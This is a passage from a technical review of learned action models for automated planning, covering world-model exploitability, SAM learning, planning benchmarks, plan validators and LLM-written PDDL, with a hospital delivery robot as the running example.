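*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while reality ranks them the other way round. If policies may change over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or, trivially, all policies score the same. Reversals are also essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies that stay fixed over time. Planners that look only a limited number of steps ahead can avoid large reversals.

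A safe action model is imperfect, so it has reversals too. As long as the soundness proof applies, they only waste time, for example when the planner chooses a long route because the model forbids a shorter one. This no longer holds if one of the proof's assumptions is false, because the model can then be wrong about the actions it allows.

### A program that passed its test and lost its games

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much damage a planner can do with a nearly perfect model. In this study, a language model reads the rules of a game and writes a program that simulates it. That program is the model, and the planner searches it for good moves. Developers usually accept such a program if it reproduces every move in a sample of random games.

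The game was a chess variant on a five-by-five board in which the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players, who survive longer. The probability that the rule decides none of 40 random games is 0.9747^40, or 36%.

Aguilar Martín first wrote by hand a program that left out the rule. It agreed with the real game in at least 98% of the states the planner visited. The planner then played using this program against the same planner using the true rules. In a second experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote twenty programs from incomplete rules and twenty from complete rules, and those that passed the random-play test were then used in play. A draw counts as half a win.

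| Model that the planner searched | Programs that passed the test | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules (fair baseline) | – | 0.495 | 0.475–0.515 |
| Hand-written, rule left out | – | 0.404 | 0.384–0.424 |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini from incomplete rules | 9 of 20 | 0.345 | 0.317–0.374 |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini from complete rules | 20 of 20 | 0.471 | 0.451–0.491 |

The hand-written program and its baseline each played 2,400 games, so the gap of 0.091 is unlikely to be luck. The nine programs that passed did even worse, 0.154 below their own baseline. They passed because the rule decided none of the games in their samples.

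Aguilar Martín chose the rule because it was rare in random play but important in good play, and such rules were hard to find. In Connect Four, every added rule that mattered much to the planner also came up regularly in random games. On small games with complete rules, the programs that passed the test were also right, or almost always right, in the states the planner visited. The study therefore shows that the gap can exist, but not how common it is.

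Aguilar Martín proves that if the rule decided none of the sampled games, the game with the rule and the game without it agree on everything in the sample, so no learner can tell from the sample which is true. SAM learning, being conservative, does not have to choose between them, because it allows only what is certain under both. Suppose the vocabulary has a fluent for "the next move is the hundredth", and it was false before every recorded move. The learned model then forbids every hundredth move, which in a game amounts to resigning, but it doesn't mislead the planner. Without that fluent, SAM learning would miss the rule just as the nine programs did.

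SAM learning also differs in its traces, which record people accomplishing tasks and probably resemble the planner's behavior more than random moves do. The ventilator cable example shows that the planner's behavior can still differ from the traces where it matters.

The study's language models failed to learn the missing rule even from examples of it. GPT-5.4-mini and a larger model from the same family each wrote twenty programs, using incomplete rules and 200 games per program, and none of the forty programs contained the rule. This finding doesn't carry over to SAM learning, which uses every triplet it receives, so it always takes a recorded exception into account if the vocabulary can express it.

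### Would more varied traces help?

The remedy for refusals is to record more kinds of situation, such as nights, winters, glass and every doorway. Aineto and Scala prove that with full observation and enough examples, their cautious and optimistic models both converge on the true one. One night-time recording of each action is enough to lift the ban on night deliveries.

The case is weaker for failures. It takes 299 deliveries to have a 95% chance of recording a condition that arises once in a hundred deliveries, and 2,995 for one that arises once in a thousand. Even then, a log of only successful runs would leave out a run that ended in a skid. New kinds of trace can also remove an accidental safeguard, as the nurse's emergency trip to the isolation room did.

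Data from the states the planner actually reaches helps most. Aguilar Martín built a small two-player game called Beacon and a program for it that was wrong only in the last round. Random players rarely reach that round, and 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games found no error. The planner that used the program lost all 1,200 games. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner, the test caught the error.

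Reinforced Planning takes this approach with the robot arm. The researchers ran the trained planner, then retrained both the world model and the planner on its rollouts, including the failures. For one network, success on the harder tasks rose from 66.6% to 84.8%. In three other comparisons, the gains were 2 to 8 percentage points. The researchers leave open when the planner will start to exploit the model again. *Back on Track* (2026) adds varied practice data and also keeps the planner's search close to the actions of an existing policy, which reduces the exploitation of errors without eliminating it.

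Better data doesn't always change the plans. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), two world models planned equally well, though one's prediction error was about eight times the other's. So a hospital can't tell from prediction accuracy alone whether another thousand recordings are worth making.

A conservative learner can't retrain on the planner's failures, because the robot must not fail. The hospital could instead have an operator drive the robot through each new kind of plan the planner produces before the robot runs it alone. An operator asked to take the direct route from the pharmacy to the ward would probably refuse and mention the cables, and the hospital would learn which fluent its vocabulary is missing.

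## What traces, benchmarks and plan checkers can reveal

An operator who refuses to drive over the ventilator cables has noticed something that isn't in the log. A hospital would rather not depend on operators to notice such things, and it might get an earlier warning from the traces, from the benchmarks researchers use to test learners, or from programs that check a plan before the robot runs it.

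### The same state and action, with different results

Suppose the log contains two pickups from the same recorded state, where the first leaves the robot holding the box and the second leaves the box on the shelf. These records are called contradictory triplets. They cannot occur with a complete vocabulary, perfect sensors and deterministic actions, so at least one of those assumptions is false.

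Two logged pickups can contradict each other without starting from the same full state, which matters in a large building, where the same full state may never occur twice. If one pickup makes holding(p) true and another leaves it false, no STRIPS model fits both, even if they involve different boxes in different rooms. SAM learning builds a model anyway, but a separate program could find every such contradiction in one more pass over the log. If the full states before the two pickups also match, a model with conditional effects can't fit both either.

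The two pickups have at least three possible explanations. The cardboard may have been greasy, which no fluent describes. The sensor in the gripper may have failed to register the box. Or the gripper may slip now and then for no reason that anyone can measure. The log looks the same in each case, so the hospital needs other data to tell them apart.

| Extra data | Grease (unmodelled fluent) | Misreading | Chance |
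|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the pickup at once with the same box | Tends to fail again | Usually reads correctly next time | Usually works |
| Add a second sensor, such as a camera on the gripper | Both show that the box stayed | The sensors disagree | Both show that the box stayed |
| Log the context, such as which box and which day | Failures cluster | Failures are usually scattered | Failures are scattered |

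Suppose the robot makes ten pickups a day for five days, and five of the fifty fail, all on the same day. If the failures were spread at random over the pickups, the probability of this clustering would be about one in 1,700.

With little data, though, it is easy to find a false cause. Suppose a log records one failed pickup, three good ones and twenty extra yes-or-no facts, each as likely to be true as false. Any one fact has a 1/8 chance of separating the failure from the successes by luck, so we should expect about two or three of the twenty to look like the explanation. To settle it, someone has to change the suspected cause on purpose, for example by greasing a box and trying the pickup again. That is fine in a test room with an empty carton, but when a failure matters, it is the sort of experiment that conservative learning was meant to avoid.

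A log can also reveal a contradiction only if it contains both outcomes. If porters switch a door closer off for one run in ten, ten recorded moves have a 65% chance of including both settings, and thirty have a 96% chance. If the closer was on in every recorded move, the log won't show the contradiction. An operator who deletes the unusual run as a failed recording also removes the evidence.

The same comparison works during use. After each action the robot can compare the state it predicted with the state it reads, and any difference means that an assumption has failed. Sometimes the difference appears before the harm, as when a leaf swings shut behind the robot and there is still time to call a porter. On a wet floor, the first difference is the skid itself, which is too late. Klassen and colleagues suggest extending this monitoring to side effects, so that it tracks what a plan has changed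 as well as whether the goal is still reachable. Such a monitor would detect the open fire door but not the bacteria.

### Two hospitals with one log

Many false assumptions never produce a contradiction. Suppose two hospitals have the same rooms, doors and robot, and the robot's motor gives off radio noise. The ward's heart monitors are shielded in the first hospital but not in the second, where they miss alarms for a few minutes after each delivery. None of the thirteen fluents describes monitors, so the same deliveries leave identical logs in both hospitals.

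Given the same log from both hospitals, a learner returns the same model, and a planner finds the same plans. A model that allows deliveries endangers patients in the second hospital, while one that forbids them makes the robot useless in the first. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a learner that allows deliveries with probability p is wrong with probability p in the second hospital and 1 − p in the first, which add up to 1. More traces don't help either, because they lengthen both logs in the same way.

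When the two hospitals differed in whether doors jam, a cautious learner could keep "not open(y,x)" as a precondition. Here there is no such literal to keep. To be harmless in every hospital that could have produced this log, the learner would have to forbid every action, even an exact repeat of a recorded delivery. Goldman and Sloan's result about unknown sensor error rates uses the same kind of argument, in which two different worlds could have produced the same data.

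A learner can prefer models with simple rules, as Jewett and colleagues' system does. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, by Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, therefore goes a little far in suggesting that every model consistent with the observations may be considered equally likely to be the real one because the learner has no reason to prefer any of them. But the preference for simple rules comes from the designer's beliefs about the world, and the log provides no evidence for it.

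No one, including a doctor, can tell two hypotheses apart using evidence that is identical under both. Medicine manages because hospital staff have evidence besides the log. For example, the technician who installed the monitors knows whether they have shielding. For gaps of this kind, an afternoon with the technician would help more than any improvement to the learner.

### Twelve domains and at most two traces

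The usual evidence that safe learning works is experimental. Juba and colleagues ran SAM learning on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, whose problems include stacking blocks, parking cars and painting floor tiles. For each domain, they generated problems, solved them with an ordinary planner that had the true action model, and fed the resulting triplets to SAM learning one at a time until the learned model was equivalent to the true one.

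SAM learning needed only one trace in eleven domains and two in the car-parking domain. The number of triplets it needed ranged from one for a sliding-tile puzzle to 72 for parking fourteen cars. On the largest floor-painting problem, SAM learning needed 16 triplets, while FAMA, an earlier learner without a safety guarantee, needed 52.

These good results suggest that the code does what the proof describes, but they are not evidence that the assumptions hold, because nothing in the experiment could have violated them. A program generated every trace from a STRIPS model, so the vocabulary was complete, every reading was correct and every action had one outcome. The researchers also chose only domains where each parameter of an action stands for a different object. The stopping rule needs the true model for comparison, which no hospital has.

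It is reasonable to test an algorithm under the conditions it was designed for, but a result such as "recovered the real action model in all twelve domains" does not show that the algorithm would do the same in a warehouse or a hospital ward.

The competition's goals have the same limitation. Klassen and colleagues point out that these benchmarks treat each goal as a complete description of what people want. A plan that reaches the goal counts as a success whatever else it changes.

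### What a later benchmark measures

Stern and colleagues give a fuller picture of learned models, using twenty competition domains. They measure:

- syntactic similarity, which compares the learned preconditions and effects with a reference model
- predictive power, which is how well the model predicts which actions can run in a set of test states, and what they change
- the solving ratio, which is the share of test problems for which a planner using the model finds a plan that works
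- the false-plan ratio, which is the share for which the planner finds a plan that can't run or misses its goal

Each learner received ten traces per domain, with some random actions mixed into the plans. The table averages the published solving ratios over the twenty domains and counts the domains in which each learner's model led to any false plan. (ROSAME is at a disadvantage here, because its designers built it for noisy data and these traces have no noise.)

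| Learner | Average share of problems solved | Domains with false plans |
|---|---|---|
| SAM learning | 80% | 0 |
| OffLAM | 90% | 2 |
| NOLAM | 75% | 1 |
| ROSAME | 54% | 9 |

SAM learning produced no false plans, as the theorem requires in domains that satisfy its assumptions, so a single false plan would have pointed to a bug. But it solved no problems in two domains and at most 20% in two more, mainly because of needless negative preconditions. None of those four domains was in the 2021 experiment. SAM learning solved at least 90% of problems in the eleven domains that the two studies share.

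OffLAM solved the most problems, partly because it assumes that no action has a negative precondition. This is true in all twenty domains, so the benchmark doesn't test the assumption. In a hospital where doors jam unless the opposite leaf is shut, the real precondition is that the opposite leaf is not open, and OffLAM would leave it out.

The benchmark contains one accidental test of a missing term, in the childsnack domain. A precondition there refers to one particular named object, and of the four algorithms only SAM learning can represent such a precondition. Every plan built on the other three models failed, even though OffLAM's model had a precision of 0.92 in predicting when actions can run and predicted their effects perfectly. Stern and colleagues warn that accuracy on test states can be a poor guide to a model's usefulness for planning.

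Another domain, goldminer, illustrates step 3 of the soundness proof. One effect never appeared as a change in the traces. OffLAM did not learn it, and all its plans failed. SAM learning did not learn it as an effect either, but kept it as a precondition and solved every problem.

The software behind the study, AMLGym, computes predictive power against a simulator, so these scores depend on having a correct copy of the environment. The false-plan ratio counts only plans that fail to run or fail to reach the goal. If the hospital were one of the twenty domains, AMLGym would count a delivery that spread bacteria as solved.

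Researchers could test the assumptions by using the same simulators differently. They could delete one fluent from the log, leave it in the simulator, and count how many plans fail. They could also write a full goal, give the planner only half of it, and count how often the plan violates the rest.

### Benchmarks for harm

In 2022, Klassen and colleagues argued that symbolic planning should have its own safety benchmarks. Reinforcement learning already had some, such as a 2017 set of small grid games.

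*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) extends SafeAgentBench, a benchmark for household robots that plan with language models. Wu, Zheng and colleagues first compiled hazard rules from safety documents and found whole categories that existing benchmarks had missed, including chemical and food hazards. A robot with no violations on the older tests might therefore still mix cleaning products that are dangerous together.

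Such tests cover half of the 2022 proposal, because a plan can complete its task and still fail them. They don't cover the other half, symbolic planners that work from learned models and incomplete goals. The benchmark by Stern and colleagues covers learned models but keeps the competition's complete goals.

### Checking a plan against a model

A plan validator takes an action model, a starting state, a goal and a plan, and simulates the plan. It checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and checks the goal at the end. If a correct planner has found a plan in a learned model, a validator that uses the same model will always approve it, even if the plan sends the robot across a freshly mopped floor.

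Validators are more useful when the plan comes from a source that may ignore preconditions, such as a language model. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks plans while the language model is still reasoning. When the model writes a word like "wait" or "alternatively", which often marks a change of direction, a program has it write out its current plan. A standard validator then labels the plan as valid, as safe but short of the goal, or as unsafe. If the plan is valid, the program ends the process so that the model can't abandon a good answer. If the plan is unsafe, the program adds an error report to the model's reasoning.

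Xu and colleagues specify that validity is relative to the task description supplied. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in turning the real task into that description, omissions in the symbolic model, or failures of perception and physical execution. In their standard benchmarks, "unsafe" mostly means that an action's preconditions don't hold. This is close to the technical meaning of "safe" in safe action models, and just as easy to misread.

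*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler checker, about 250 lines of hand-written rules that block household actions whose preconditions fail, such as picking up an object before finding it. The rules track where the robot has arrived and what it has found, is holding, has opened and has turned on. They do not track other properties, such as whether an object is hot, wet or breakable. The check takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan, and it raised the share of steps that a household simulator reported as successful by up to 11 percentage points. Because the rules don't use the simulator's reports, this gain is independent evidence that the checker works.

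Bui and colleagues also found a broken checker. The program was meant to decide whether a plan had achieved its goal, but it scored only 8% on the reference plans. Running a checker on plans already known to be good takes little effort, and without this test a low score caused by the checker can be mistaken for bad planning.

### Models that parse, can be solved and are wrong

Language models can also write the planning files, leaving the search to an ordinary planner. The obvious checks are whether a file parses and whether a planner can solve it, but a file can pass both and still describe the wrong problem.

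*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations are semantically correct on one benchmark. The figures come from *Planetarium*, by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). The lower figure is for GPT-4o without extra training, and the upper one is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model, after training on the task. Both models are now old, and the test was narrower than the range suggests. The language models were given the action model and wrote only the starting state and the goal, in three simple domains.

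The survey's range omits the most important detail, which is that about seven in ten of GPT-4o's files described a problem that a planner could solve but that didn't match the reference. Of all its files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% could be solved, so a solver alone would have passed nearly all of them. Zuo and colleagues found the mismatches by turning each file and a correct one into graphs, adding any goal facts that had to hold anyway, and testing whether the graphs matched. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because the models often added object types to domains that have none, and accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored this.

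Small models seem to fail more visibly. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models in thirteen domains. Before training, 70% to 85% of their files parsed, and a planner could solve only 10% to 38% of those. In a typical case, the file leaves out a road between two towns, so no truck can move. The language model can fix this kind of mistake when given the planner's error message, but a solvable file that names the wrong town produces no error. The improvement in solvability comes from removing errors that were already visible.

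In the hospital, the danger is that a nurse's spoken request is translated into a well-formed goal that names the wrong room. The soundness theorem then guarantees that the robot's plan will deliver the medicine to that room.

### Treating unlisted facts as unknown

Planning files treat unlisted facts differently in the starting state and the goal. The starting state is closed-world, so any unlisted fact counts as false, as the missing door reading did. If the vocabulary has a fluent wet(x) and nobody has checked the ward, the planner treats the floor as dry. The goal is open-world, as Zuo and colleagues note, so any fact it doesn't mention, such as whether the fire door is open, may be true or false when the plan ends.

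Wu and colleagues argue that a closed-world starting state does not suit a robot that sees only part of its surroundings. Their system uses open-world logic, which treats an unlisted fact as unknown. A language model proposes a plan, and a reasoning program checks it against formal hazard rules, such as one about metal pots in a running microwave. If the program finds a hazard, it returns its chain of reasoning so that the language model can repair the plan. If the answer depends on an unknown fact, the system asks the user.

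On a new set of home safety tasks, the system took no hazardous actions and needed 1.1 rounds of correction on average. It achieved only 77.3% of the goal conditions, though this was more than any system it was compared with. A language model drafted the rules from safety documents and cited its sources, but an expert had to approve each one. The team produced 92 rules in two days. Checking a single step takes heavy computation, so the system checks all the steps of a plan in parallel, and Wu and colleagues don't propose it for fast reactions. The system also relies on a three-stage camera pipeline for properties such as temperature and material, and the pipeline can get these wrong.

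Open-world logic helps when a value is missing, but not when the vocabulary lacks the predicate itself. If the vocabulary includes wet(x) and there is no reading for the ward, the robot would ask before driving in, and a nurse could check the floor. If nobody is free to answer, the delivery waits, much as it does when a conservative learner has never seen a night-time trace. Without wet(x), the system can't represent whether the floor is wet, even as an unknown, so it can't ask.
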